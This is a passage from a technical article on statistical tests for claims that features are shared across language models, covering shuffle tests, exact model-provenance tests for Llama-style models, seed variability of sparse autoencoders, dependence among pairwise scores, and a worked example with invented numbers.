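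In the example, shuffled correlations would average 0.49, and only 5 percent would exceed 0.51. A pair with 375 shared firings would no longer be significant, while one with 450 shared firings and a correlation of 0.59 would easily pass the test.

The test needs many occurrences of each token. A token that appears only once cannot move, and a shuffle leaves on average one occurrence of each distinct token in place. If a text of 30,000 tokens contains 6,000 distinct ones, about 20 percent of its rows stay correctly matched. Occurrences in the same document also tend to share a topic, so shuffling them individually can still give too many false positives. Using only one occurrence of each token per document reduces this problem but leaves less data.

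The test also conditions only on the current token. Even an untrained transformer combines information from earlier tokens, so two features may both respond more strongly to "York" after "New" without either model having learned anything about the city. The researcher could group the rows by the last two tokens, but most two-token sequences occur only once in a short text. Randomised networks are a better baseline for this effect because they also process the earlier tokens.

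A more serious objection is that conditioning on the token discards real similarity between features that respond to particular tokens. Two features that fire on every "on" and nowhere else would get a p-value of 1, just as features that fire only on first tokens do under document shuffling. Many of the universal neurons in GPT-2 respond to a single word or part of a word, and this test would miss most of those matches. Missing matches between SAE features that respond to one word may be acceptable, since SAEs find such features in untrained networks too.

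Shuffling within tokens is harder to accept as a test for features that group different words together. A neuron that responds to words beginning with "b" depends only on the current token, but an untrained network would not be expected to treat "bat" and "ball" alike. Suppose two trained models each have a feature that fires on the same 100 equally common words. The features have a correlation of 1, and shuffling within tokens cannot lower it. A feature that fires on just one of those words, as in an untrained network, would have a correlation of only 0.1 with either of them. A comparison with randomised pairs could therefore detect the learned grouping. A researcher can keep both kinds of evidence by computing the between-token and within-token parts of the covariance separately and comparing each with the same quantity in randomised pairs.

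## Llama-architecture models: exact tests of independent training

Comparisons with randomised networks require many networks, and their results depend on how the researcher randomises the weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, avoid both problems by testing instead whether two models have a common origin, for example because someone made one by fine-tuning (further training) the other. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. The test is exact, so if the null hypothesis is true, every possible p-value is equally likely.

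Only the starting weights count as random, so two models with separately drawn starting weights count as independent even if they learn from the same text or one learns to imitate the other's outputs.

### Why every order of neurons is equally likely

Zhu and colleagues mainly study models with the architecture of Llama, a family of models that Meta publishes with their weights. Each neuron (or "hidden unit") in these models computes two weighted sums of the layer's inputs $\mathbf{x}$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to one of them, and multiplies the results:

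$$h_i = \sigma(\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}) .$$

The layer's output is $\sum_i h_i\mathbf{d}_i$, where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the list of neuron $i$'s output weights. As in other networks, reordering the neurons leaves the output unchanged as long as each neuron's weights $\mathbf{g}_i$, $\mathbf{u}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ move together.

Before training, each neuron's weights come from the same random distribution, so any order of the same neurons is equally likely. Standard training methods then update every neuron by the same rule. If neurons 1 and 2 had started in each other's places, training on the same text would have produced the same model with those two neurons swapped. For a training procedure $A$, starting weights $\theta^0$ and any reordering $\pi$,

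$$A\big(\pi(\theta^0)\big) = \pi\big(A(\theta^0)\big) .$$

A researcher can reorder the neurons of a trained model to get another model that training was just as likely to produce. This gives copies that are exchangeable with the original, without any retraining. The researcher then scores how similar the original and each copy are to a second model. If the second model is independent of the first, the original's score is equally likely to take any rank among all the scores.

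The proof requires that neither the distribution of initial weights nor the training rule depends on a neuron's position. A learning rate that varied with position would violate this condition. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also violates it if the analysis treats the choice of neurons as fixed. Zhu and colleagues extend the proof to dropout by treating that choice as random. They assume nothing about how the second model was produced, so developers can test someone else's model knowing only how they trained their own.

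### Recovering the original order

With 99 reordered copies, no p-value can be below 0.01. To get smaller ones, Zhu and colleagues use a statistic whose distribution under the null hypothesis is already known. They describe each neuron by its weights $\mathbf{u}_i$ or by its activations, and compute the cosine similarity of every neuron in a layer of model A with every neuron in the same layer of model B. (For activations with a mean of zero, this is the activation correlation.) One-to-one assignment then gives each neuron a partner. The statistic is the rank correlation between the neurons' positions in A and their partners' positions in B:

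$$r_s = 1-\frac{6\sum_i \big(i-m(i)\big)^2}{h(h^2-1)} ,$$

where $h$ is the number of neurons in the layer and $m(i)$ is the position of neuron $i$'s partner.

Suppose every neuron in a hypothetical four-neuron layer has an equally close counterpart in both a fine-tuned copy and a separately trained model.

| Position in model A | Responds to | Partner's position in the fine-tuned copy | Partner's position in the separate model |
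|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commas | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | Digits | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | French | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Code | 4 | 2 |

For the fine-tuned copy, $r_s$ is 1. One of the 24 possible orders gives that value, so the p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. For the separate model, the squared differences add up to 10, so $r_s$ is 0. Thirteen of the 24 orders give 0 or more, so the p-value is 0.54.

The textbook $t$ formula gives the p-value for real layers, with the number of neurons in place of the number of tokens. Suppose fine-tuning leaves only 5 percent of 10,000 neurons recognisable and the rest are matched at random. Then $r_s$ is about 0.05, and the p-value is about 0.0000003.

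The proof holds for any fixed text, and Zhu and colleagues even used sequences of random tokens for their exact test on activations. Dependence between tokens, rare firing and shared input can make a common origin harder to detect, but they cannot raise the false positive rate above the test's significance level.

Fisher's method combines the p-values $p_\ell$ of the 32 layers into

$$-2\sum_{\ell=1}^{32}\ln p_\ell ,$$

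which follows a chi-squared distribution with 64 degrees of freedom if the null hypothesis is true. If every layer had a p-value of 0.2, for example, the combined p-value would be about 0.0015. Fisher's method requires independent p-values. The layers meet this requirement because the order of neurons in each layer is a separate random draw, whereas a test that shuffles inputs must use the same shuffle for every layer.

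### Results for 21 models

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 published models with the Llama-7B architecture. They knew from public documentation that 69 pairs had a common origin and 141 did not. For all 69, the p-values from matching weights and from matching activations were too small to represent in a computer's standard number format. For the other 141, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table shows six comparisons with Llama 2-7B. Output difference is the logarithm of a measure of how much two models' next-token predictions differ, so lower values mean more similar predictions.

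| Model compared with Llama 2-7B | Origin | Output difference | p, matching weights | p, matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Separate | −11.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | Separate | −10.69 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | Separate | −8.38 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Llama 2 | −10.87 | $<10^{-307}$ | $<10^{-307}$ |
| Code Llama-7B | Llama 2 | −10.62 | $<10^{-307}$ | $<10^{-307}$ |
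| Llemma-7B | Llama 2 | −10.24 | $<10^{-307}$ | $<10^{-307}$ |

Llemma is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, and its origin was still detectable after training since Llama 2 that Zhu and colleagues put at 750 billion tokens. Llama-7B's and Amber's predictions are closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama's and Llemma's are, so similar behaviour is a poor guide to origin. The straight-line distance between two models' weights was also unreliable in earlier work. When Zhu and colleagues ranked that distance among the distances for 99 reordered copies, every related pair got the lowest possible p-value of 0.01.

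### Models with different architectures

The exact test requires layers with equal numbers of neurons, and someone who copies a model can defeat it by reordering the neurons. When Zhu and colleagues disguised Llama 2-7B without changing its outputs, matching the weights gave a p-value of 0.52.

For such cases, the researchers match the neurons twice, once by $\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$ and once by $\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$, and compute the rank correlation between the two sets of partners. A copied neuron should have the same partner both times, even if its position has changed. This double matching detected the disguised copy. It also works on individual layers of models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by removing parts of Llama 3.1-8B, and the test matched all 28 layers of the smaller model, in order, to layers of the larger one, leaving four of the larger model's layers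 unmatched. For models whose neurons have only one weighted sum, such as GPT-2, the researchers first train a Llama-style layer to imitate each model's original layer, then compare the imitations.

The result behaves like a p-value, but there is no proof that it is one. Reordering either model's neurons changes both sets of partners in the same way, so the agreement between them does not change, and reordered copies cannot show how much agreement to expect by chance. Zhu and colleagues rely instead on the 141 unrelated pairs, whose values were close to evenly spread. This evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because by their count the 21 models descend from only six trained from scratch, which form 15 pairs.

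They also trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, whose design is openly documented, on the same text but with different starting weights and text order. The double-matching value fell at each of four checkpoints, from 0.81 to 0.027. Four values are too few to establish a trend, and the last checkpoint came after only 18 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the number used to train Llama 2. Repeating the comparison on fully trained pairs would show whether the decline was a coincidence.

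Double matching can also detect similarity that does not come from a common starting point. To simulate a determined copier, Zhu and colleagues replaced each layer of neurons in Vicuna, one at a time, with a new layer trained from random weights to reproduce the old layer's outputs. Every new layer had a value below $10^{-26}$ when compared with the corresponding layer of Llama 2, because its neurons had learned the same function. The test could therefore wrongly indicate that two models are related if they separately learned enough closely matching neurons.

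The p-values are spread evenly, which suggests that few neurons in the unrelated Llama models match the same partner on both weighted sums. If 1 percent of 10,000 neurons in each of 32 layers matched the same partner on both, and the other partners were random, the combined p-value would typically be about one in ten million. This calculation counts only neurons that match on both sums and are in corresponding layers. Gurnee and colleagues searched every layer and compared activations, so their finding that 1 to 5 percent of neurons are universal is compatible with this result.

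### Common origin and shared features

A high p-value in the exact test is not evidence against shared features. In the four-neuron example, the separately trained model had a counterpart for every neuron, and the test still gave a p-value of 0.54. The same would be true of 10,000 neurons with perfect counterparts, because separate training doesn't make the comma neuron take the same position in both models. For the two OLMo models, the exact tests on weights and activations gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.82, even though these models differ in much the same way as the GPT-2 models in which Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons.

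A low p-value on the exact test matters for universality, because features that one model inherited from another are not evidence that independent training produces the same features. The test would therefore be a useful check before comparing published models. It confirmed, for example, that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2-70B. It could also be applied to Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B, two models from one developer that Lan and colleagues compared. Two SAEs that start from the same random weights could also have matching features at the same positions for that reason alone.

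The usual measures of feature similarity cannot replace the statistic in the exact test. Best-match correlations, CKA and SVCCA ignore the order of the neurons, so every reordered copy of a model would get the same score as the original, as in Zhou and Salhan's shuffle before matching. Ignoring order is right for measuring similarity, but the exact test relies on the randomness of that order. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), reordering a model's units clearly lowered a score based on direct comparison of weights but barely affected scores based on CKA.

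### Where the randomness comes from

Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, distinguish tests that assume random sampling from tests based on randomness that an experimenter introduced. Their example of the second kind is Ronald Fisher's experiment with a woman who claimed to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher gave her eight cups in random order, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to choose four cups, so if she were guessing, she would identify all four milk-first cups with probability 1/70. This holds even if she favours certain patterns, because the probability comes from the random order of the cups. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the random starting weights correspond to the order of the cups, and the second model corresponds to her answers.

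Other tests of origin have to assume what unrelated models look like. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) calculates p-values by assuming that the matrix aligning two unrelated models' weights is equally likely to be any rotation or reflection, so the p-values are only as reliable as that assumption. *TokenPrint* (2026) instead scores the similarity of models' preferred next tokens. A related pair scores higher than an unrelated one about 86 percent of the time, which is informative but far from conclusive for a single pair.

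Training usually includes a second known random step, the shuffling of the training text. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the shuffled order to test for independent training when a model's weights are not available. Models remember recent training text better, so a model's derivative tends to assign higher probability to passages that the original saw later. An independent model would show this pattern only by chance. For more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that separately trained models can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

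Researchers cannot use the random initial weights or the random order of the training text to test a claim of shared features. In a study of universality, they normally know that the models differed in both, so the null hypothesis of independent training is true by design. They want to know whether training led the models to the same features, and that outcome was not drawn at random from a known set of possibilities.

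A researcher could create the randomness needed for an exact test by experiment, at least for one feature at a time. They could prepare eight networks, randomly choose four to train on text that includes Arabic, and train the other four on text without it. They would score each network by its best-match correlation with the Arabic feature of a ninth model. If including Arabic made no difference to any network's score, the four Arabic-trained networks would have the four highest scores with probability 1/70, as in the tea experiment. The test would be exact even if the tokens were dependent, but it would require training eight models to learn about one property of the text.

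Randomising the test passages takes fewer resources. The researcher writes two versions of each passage, one with some property and one without, and tosses a coin to decide which version to give both models. If a feature does not respond to the property, its activations do not depend on the coin tosses, so an exact test can compare the observed difference in activation between versions with the differences under other possible tosses. Significant results for a feature in each model would show that both features respond to the property, though they could still respond differently to everything else.

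## Repeated training runs: models as the unit of replication

The unit of replication is what a study must sample afresh for its result to generalise. This is the document if the claim is about one pair of models, and the model if the claim is about language models in general. A general claim therefore needs some repetition of training, although that is expensive, and if the features come from SAEs, the SAE training run matters too.

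Suppose a researcher summarises how well two models match in a single score, such as the average best-match correlation. The score for models $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + a_j + e_{ij} + t_{ij} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score over all the models that the same kind of training could have produced, and $a_i$ is how far above or below average model $i$ scores when matched with other models. The term $e_{ij}$ is specific to the pair and its SAEs, and $t_{ij}$ is the error from using a limited text. More text shrinks only $t_{ij}$. If scores vary between pairs of models with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 1 million independent tokens give a text error of 0.005, then 100 million tokens cut the text error to 0.0005. But the standard error from using one pair's score to estimate $\mu$ only falls from 0.0502 to 0.0500.

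### How far two SAEs on one model agree

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much of this variation comes from SAE training alone. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same text, in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Both SAEs take the same activations as input, so their weights are directly comparable. They matched features one-to-one to maximize the total cosine similarity between encoder vectors (the weights that detect each feature), then did the same separately for decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

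By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

Loosening this strict rule would not turn most of the missing features into good matches, because most pairs in the Pythia comparison are either close counterparts or only weakly related. Pairs on which the two assignments disagree have an average similarity of 0.33. By comparison, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 candidates in 768 dimensions would have an average similarity of at most about 0.16. Letting features share partners left the percentage almost unchanged, so one-to-one assignment does not explain the missing features either.

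Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of appearing in another run, only about 1 percent ($0.58^8$) would be missing from all eight. So some features must recur in nearly every run and others in almost none. The features that fired least often tended to have no counterpart, although some unmatched features fired more often than the shared ones.

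Many of the unmatched features are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description could predict with 86.5 percent accuracy which passages activate the feature, yet the feature's assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who found such a feature in one model but not in another could easily mistake this for a difference between the models.

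The overlap also depends on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, SAEs that use ReLU and a penalty on total activation, like those of Bricken and colleagues, overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the highest activations on each token. Gated SAEs, which are trained with the same kind of penalty, also overlapped more than TopK SAEs. The difference between ReLU and TopK remained when Paulo and Belrose controlled for the number of active features. They suggest that TopK's abrupt cut-off may allow training to settle on a wider range of solutions. Larger SAEs and SAEs with more active features overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. Earlier studies had reported more than 90 percent overlap on GPT-2, but with smaller ReLU SAEs.

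Shared seeds can produce the opposite error, because a ceiling estimated from two SAEs with the same seed would be too high. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. They think an earlier study's success in matching features between adjacent layers probably depended on the shared seed.

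### A ceiling for scores between models

An overlap score between two models means little without the score for two SAEs trained on one model, obtained with the same SAE design, text and matching rule. If two SAEs on either model alone overlapped by 30 percent, then a 30 percent overlap between the models would be as much as the method could be expected to find, even though it looks low by itself. Paulo and Belrose's percentages cannot serve as this ceiling for a study of activation correlations, because they were calculated from weights.

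Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) designed the comparison in *Towards Universality* around such a reference. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, which accesses earlier tokens directly, with Mamba-130M, which carries information forward in a running state. Both models were trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24, then used activations on 1 million tokens to find each Pythia feature's best match among the features of all the Mamba SAEs.

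They repeated the search in a second Pythia trained from another seed, then in a second set of SAEs trained on the first Pythia. The first comparison keeps the architecture the same, and the second keeps the whole model the same. The table gives average best-match correlations, and its last column shows Mamba's score as a percentage of the ceiling.

| Setting | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythias | Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia | Share of ceiling |
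|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 | 84% |
| SAEs with twice as many features | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 88% |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 89% |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 90% |

In the main comparison, retraining the SAE alone lowers the average from 1 to 0.806. Retraining Pythia lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture by a further 0.044. Retraining the SAE therefore lowers the average more than the other two changes combined. With TopK SAEs (third row), the score for Pythia and Mamba is lower than in the main comparison, but the ceiling falls by more, so the lower score is not evidence that the models have less in common.

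The 0.044 difference is a weak estimate of the effect of architecture, because its sign depends on which model supplies the features. When Wang and colleagues started from Mamba's features and searched Pythia for matches, the average correlation was 0.74, higher than the 0.71 to 0.72 between the two Pythias. They attribute this to Mamba having more layers of simple features, which match easily.

Simple features also affect how to interpret the high averages. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, and features with correlations near 1 mostly respond to a single token. SAEs also find such features in untrained networks, but Wang and colleagues did not include an untrained pair. They did compare each feature's correlation with its match in Mamba to its correlation with its match in the second Pythia, which accounts for how easy the feature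 is to match. For more than 60 percent of features, the two correlations differed by less than 0.05.

To test significance, they replaced the Mamba SAE with 16 random ones in turn, each with the same number of features and the same sparsity. They fitted a normal distribution to the 16 averages and calculated that a random SAE would average above 0.196 less than 1 percent of the time. Ranking the real score among 16 random ones could not give a p-value below 1/17, or 0.059, so the 1 percent figure depends on the normal distribution, though the real score of 0.681 is so far above 0.196 that this hardly matters. The more important limit is that every repetition used the same trained Pythia and Mamba, so the test gives strong evidence about these two models but doesn't measure how much the result would vary with others.

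### Ten pairs from five models

Training five models gives ten pairs, but the ten results aren't independent, because each pair shares a model with six of the other nine. If one model happens to match the others badly, all four of its pairs score low. Wang and colleagues' comparisons with a third architecture, RWKV, show a similar pattern. Averaged over both directions, Pythia and Mamba scored 0.71, while RWKV scored 0.55 with Pythia and 0.63 with Mamba.

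In the formula for $s_{ij}$, two pairs that share a model have one $a_i$ in common. With enough text to ignore $t_{ij}$, the correlation between their scores is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{2\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2} ,$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of $a_i$ and $e_{ij}$. It lies between 0 and 0.5. With $N$ models, each pair shares a model with $2(N-2)$ others, so the effective number of pairs is

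$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N(N-1)/2}{1+2(N-2)\rho} .$$

For five models and $\rho = 0.4$, this is $10/3.4$, or about three.

| Models | Pairs | Effective pairs if $\rho=0.2$ | Effective pairs if $\rho=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 45 | 10.7 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 190 | 23.2 | 12.3 |

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but the effective number of pairs grows only in proportion to the number of models. A test that ignores this produces too many false positives. Suppose a researcher subtracts a baseline from each of the ten scores and applies an ordinary $t$ test to the differences. If the true average difference is zero, the differences are normally distributed, and $\rho$ is 0.4, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level gives a false positive more than 20 percent of the time, because the true standard error is about twice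 the one the test estimates.

Comparing one reference model with four others, as in the study of five GPT-2 models, has the same defect, because all four scores contain the reference model's $a_i$. With $\rho = 0.4$, they count as only $4/2.2$, or 1.8, independent scores, and adding more models cannot raise this above $1/\rho$, or 2.5. The four scores are independent if the reference model is treated as fixed, but the conclusion then applies only to how well new models match that one.

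A one-sided sign-flip test needs at least five separate pairs of models to reach the usual 0.05 threshold. The researcher trains ten models, divides them into five pairs, and subtracts the score of each pair's randomised counterpart from the pair's own score. If training makes no difference, each of the five differences is as likely to be negative as positive. The test compares the observed average with the averages from all 32 combinations of signs. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/32, or 0.031, which occurs when all five differences are positive. With four pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625. Flipping the signs of all ten pairs that can be made from five models would seem to allow a p-value of 1/1024, but those signs are not independent because the pairs share models.

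### Methods from brain imaging

Neuroscientists get data with the same structure when they scan the brains of several people watching the same film. They correlate a brain region's activity between every two viewers, a method called inter-subject correlation. *Inter-Subject Correlation in fMRI* has 37 subjects and therefore 666 dependent correlations. With $\rho = 0.4$, these would be equivalent to about 23 independent ones. *Inter-subject synchrony as an index of functional specialization in early childhood* explains that each of its 67 participants contributes to 66 of the correlations, which makes many of them related.

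Chen, Shin and colleagues (2016), in *Untangling the relatedness among correlations, part I*, examined nonparametric methods for such data. One method resamples subjects instead of pairs. For language models, the researcher draws five models with replacement from the five available and recomputes the average score over their pairs. If the draw is models 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, pairs involving model 2 drop out and pairs of model 1 with another model count twice. The researcher excludes the pair of model 1 with itself because its score would be perfect. Repeating this many times shows how much the average depends on the choice of models. But with only five models, a draw contains 3.4 different ones on average, which is too few for a reliable confidence interval.

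Shuffling whole models can test whether two groups differ. To see whether architecture affects similarity, a researcher could train four transformers and four Mambas and compute how much higher the average score is within architectures than between them. They would then reassign the eight models to two groups of four, moving each model's scores with it. There are 35 distinct ways to split the models, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/35, or 0.029. With three models of each architecture it would be 0.1, and with Wang and colleagues' two Pythias and one Mamba it would be 1/3.

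The same test can show whether a score between two models is really below the ceiling. The researcher trains four SAEs on each model, which gives 12 pairs of SAEs on the same model and 16 pairs across models. If the two models had the same features, the eight SAEs would be interchangeable. The test requires no new language models.

Chen, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *Untangling the relatedness among correlations, Part II*, used a mixed-effects model instead. It applies Fisher's transformation to each correlation and estimates the terms of

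$$z_{ij} = \mu + a_i + a_j + e_{ij} ,$$

treating the $a_i$ as random draws from a population of subjects. These are called crossed random effects, because each correlation belongs to two subjects at once. The method yields a standard error for $\mu$ that allows for the overlap between pairs. It can also include other explanations for a high score, such as two models having a similar size. *Trait paranoia shapes inter-subject synchrony in brain activity*, which applied the method to 231 pairs from 22 people, cites evidence that it controls false positives and has good power. A later version, by Chen, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling the Relatedness among Correlations, Part III*, uses Bayesian estimation.

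Standard software treats the first and second members of a pair as different kinds of subject, so it needs an adjustment. *Dyadic Person Similarity Predicts Similarity in Face Judgements* describes the usual procedure, which is to enter the data twice and then correct the degrees of freedom, because the copies contain no new information.

Text can have its own random effect. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that a result about a mental process must hold for other participants and other stimuli, and recommends crossed random effects for both. In a comparison of language models, the models take the place of participants and the documents take the place of stimuli. If documents vary in how much similarity they reveal, with variance $\sigma_c^2$, the variance of the average score over $N$ models and $D$ documents is about

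$$\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{N}+\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{N(N-1)}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{D} .$$

Adding documents reduces only the last term. The first term usually dominates, and a study with few models cannot estimate it well. A standard deviation estimated from five independent, normally distributed values has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The standard error from a mixed-effects model fitted to five language models is thus very uncertain.

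### What a seed repeats

Recent studies of language models treat whole runs as observations, but a "seed" can control very different things. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, asked five models to list animals and studied when a model switched from one category, such as farm animals, to another. They generated lists from 100 random seeds for each model, and they state that every significance test treated a seed as one unit of replication. Averaging within a list before testing is sound, since the items in one list depend on one another. But to test steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, they pooled the individual switches from all the lists and applied Fisher's exact test, as if each switch were independent.

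These seeds control which words a trained model outputs. A very small p-value therefore shows that another 100 lists from the same model would give a similar result. The evidence that the result holds across models is that in all five, the next item had a lower probability just before a switch. If the models were independent and either direction were equally likely, the probability that all five would show this would be 1/32. But the models come from three families, and one of the two Llama models is a cut-down version of the other. Counting families instead of models gives 1/8.

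In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) studied SAEs that add random noise to their activations. They trained most versions of the SAE 13 times, each time from a different seed. Each run gave one value for each measure, such as the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduced. To compare two versions, they pooled the 26 values, repeatedly split them at random into two groups of 13, and counted how often the difference between the groups was at least as large as the observed one.

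With $n$ runs per version, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

$$\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}} ,$$

which is 0.1 for three runs, 0.029 for four and 0.00000019 for 13. Baker and Li chose 13 because it is the smallest number that can reach five standard deviations, a far stricter standard than 0.05. Four runs would be enough for the usual threshold if the two groups did not overlap at all. In one comparison, the averages were 0.828 and 0.846, a small difference, but the runs varied so little that no shuffle matched it. In another, the difference was 0.0003 and the p-value 0.39.

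All these SAEs were trained on one layer of one small language model, so the p-values support claims about retraining the SAE on that model. Applying the same design to cross-model similarity would also require retraining the language models, because extra SAE runs on the same models reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the SAEs.

### The cost of retraining, and what one pair can show

Few researchers can afford to train ten large models for a significance test. They can instead repeat training at a small scale, as Wang and colleagues did with models of about 150 million parameters, and then check a single pair of large models. The small models show how much scores vary between training runs, but researchers have to assume that the variation is similar at the larger scale. The scores themselves may change with scale. Wang and colleagues' scores were higher at 2.8 billion parameters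 in all three comparisons, including the ceiling.

Published models can also serve as repetitions if none is derived from another. They differ in training text, size and design, so a match that recurs across them is more general than one that recurs across seeds. If a match does not recur, however, the researcher cannot tell which difference was responsible.

A single pair of models can show that the two share a feature. For example, an Arabic-script feature in one model might have a correlation of 0.9 with a feature in the other on documents not used to choose the match. If the correlation is far lower for an untrained pair, the two trained models share that feature on that kind of text. A single pair can also refute a claim that every model has a certain feature, but only after several SAEs have failed to find it in one of the models.

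How common the match is among models is a different matter. If $N$ independent pairs all show it, the one-sided 95 percent lower limit on the share of all such pairs that would show it is

$$0.05^{1/N} .$$

If every independent pair of models tested shows a correlation, the one-sided 95 percent lower confidence bound on the share of all such pairs that would show it is 5 percent for one pair, 55 percent for five pairs and 90 percent for 29. A study that matches 10,000 features between two models still has only one pair.

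## The tests compared, and a complete test worked through

Each test in this table removes one possible source of similarity between two models and leaves the others in place. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the removed source contributed to the observed score.

| Test | What the researcher shuffles or replaces | What stays fixed | Null hypothesis | Unit of replication | Strongest claim after a rejection |
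|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token shuffle | Order of tokens in model B | Each feature's activation values | The two features are independent | Token | The features are dependent, provided the tokens are independent |
| Document shuffle with repeated search | Order of documents in model B | Runs, positions and relations among B's features | B's features are independent of A's, apart from position | Document | Neither the search nor position explains the match |
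| Shuffle within tokens | B's activations among occurrences of one token | The token each activation belongs to | The features are independent given the current token | Occurrence of a token | The features also agree about context |
| Rotated layer | B's neurons, by random mixtures of them | The text and the layer's information | Neurons match no better than mixtures | None: the result concerns these layers | Single neurons are meaningful units to compare |
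| Random pairing | Partners of the matched features | The two sets of features | Matched pairs agree no better than random pairs | Family of features | The matching carries information about the weights |
| Randomised networks | Trained weights | Text, architecture and search | Training made no difference | Randomised network | Training increased the similarity |
| Reordered neurons | Order of A's neurons | What each model computes | The models started from independent random weights | Set of starting weights | The models have a common origin |
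| Regrouped SAEs | The model to which each SAE is assigned | Scores between SAEs | SAEs on the two models are interchangeable | SAE training run | The models differ by more than SAE training explains |
| Retrained models | Signs of the differences between trained and randomised pairs | Sizes of those differences | Training makes no difference on average | Separate pair of models | Models trained this way tend to share features |

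Four of these tests can assess a match between two particular features. The next table shows their results for hypothetical pairs in which both features fire equally strongly on the same tokens, so every pair has a correlation of 1. "Yes" means the test rejects its null hypothesis given enough text.

| Both features fire on | Token shuffle | Document shuffle | Shuffle within tokens | Randomised networks |
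|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first token of every document | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Every "however" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Every occurrence of 100 words with related meanings | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Bank", but only where it refers to money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tests agree only on the last pair, which depends on context that we would not expect an untrained network to interpret. For the other pairs, the conclusion depends on whether the researcher counts position, single words or learned groups of words as similarity.

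The remaining tests concern whole layers or models, and their results can disagree completely with those of the first four. The reordered-neuron test can give a non-significant result even when every neuron has a counterpart in the other model. Random pairing can reject its null hypothesis when only the broad topics match.

### One claim through a complete test

All the numbers in this example are invented. Models A and B tokenize text the same way, and each has an SAE with 16,384 features. The researcher has picked two features of A's SAE in advance. Feature 812 fires on quantities and ingredients in recipes, and feature 2040 fires on the word "however". The researcher claims that each has a counterpart in model B.

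The researcher first decides what would count as a counterpart. She plans to reuse the explanation of A's feature for its match in B, so she sets the minimum correlation at 0.71, where each feature accounts for half of the other's variance. She also requires that the match depend on training, because a match that any network would produce from the same text is not evidence of what the models learned.

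The sample consists of 20,000 web documents, with no duplicates and no two from the same site. The researcher runs the first 250 tokens of each document through both models, leaving out the beginning-of-text token. The documents are then randomly divided into two halves. A feature must fire in at least 100 documents in each half to be included.

| Step | Feature 812 (recipes) | Feature 2040 ("however") |
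|---|---|---|
| Best match on the first half | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Same pair on the second half, with 95% interval | 0.82 (0.77 to 0.87) | 0.94 (0.93 to 0.95) |
| Document shuffles, max-statistic method | p = 0.001 | p = 0.001 |
| 39 randomised copies of model B | p = 0.025 | p = 0.65 |
| Correlation within tokens, with 95% interval | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.80) | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |
| Ceiling from four more SAEs on model A | 0.90 | – |
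| Average over nine retrained models, with 95% interval | 0.79 (0.74 to 0.84) | – |

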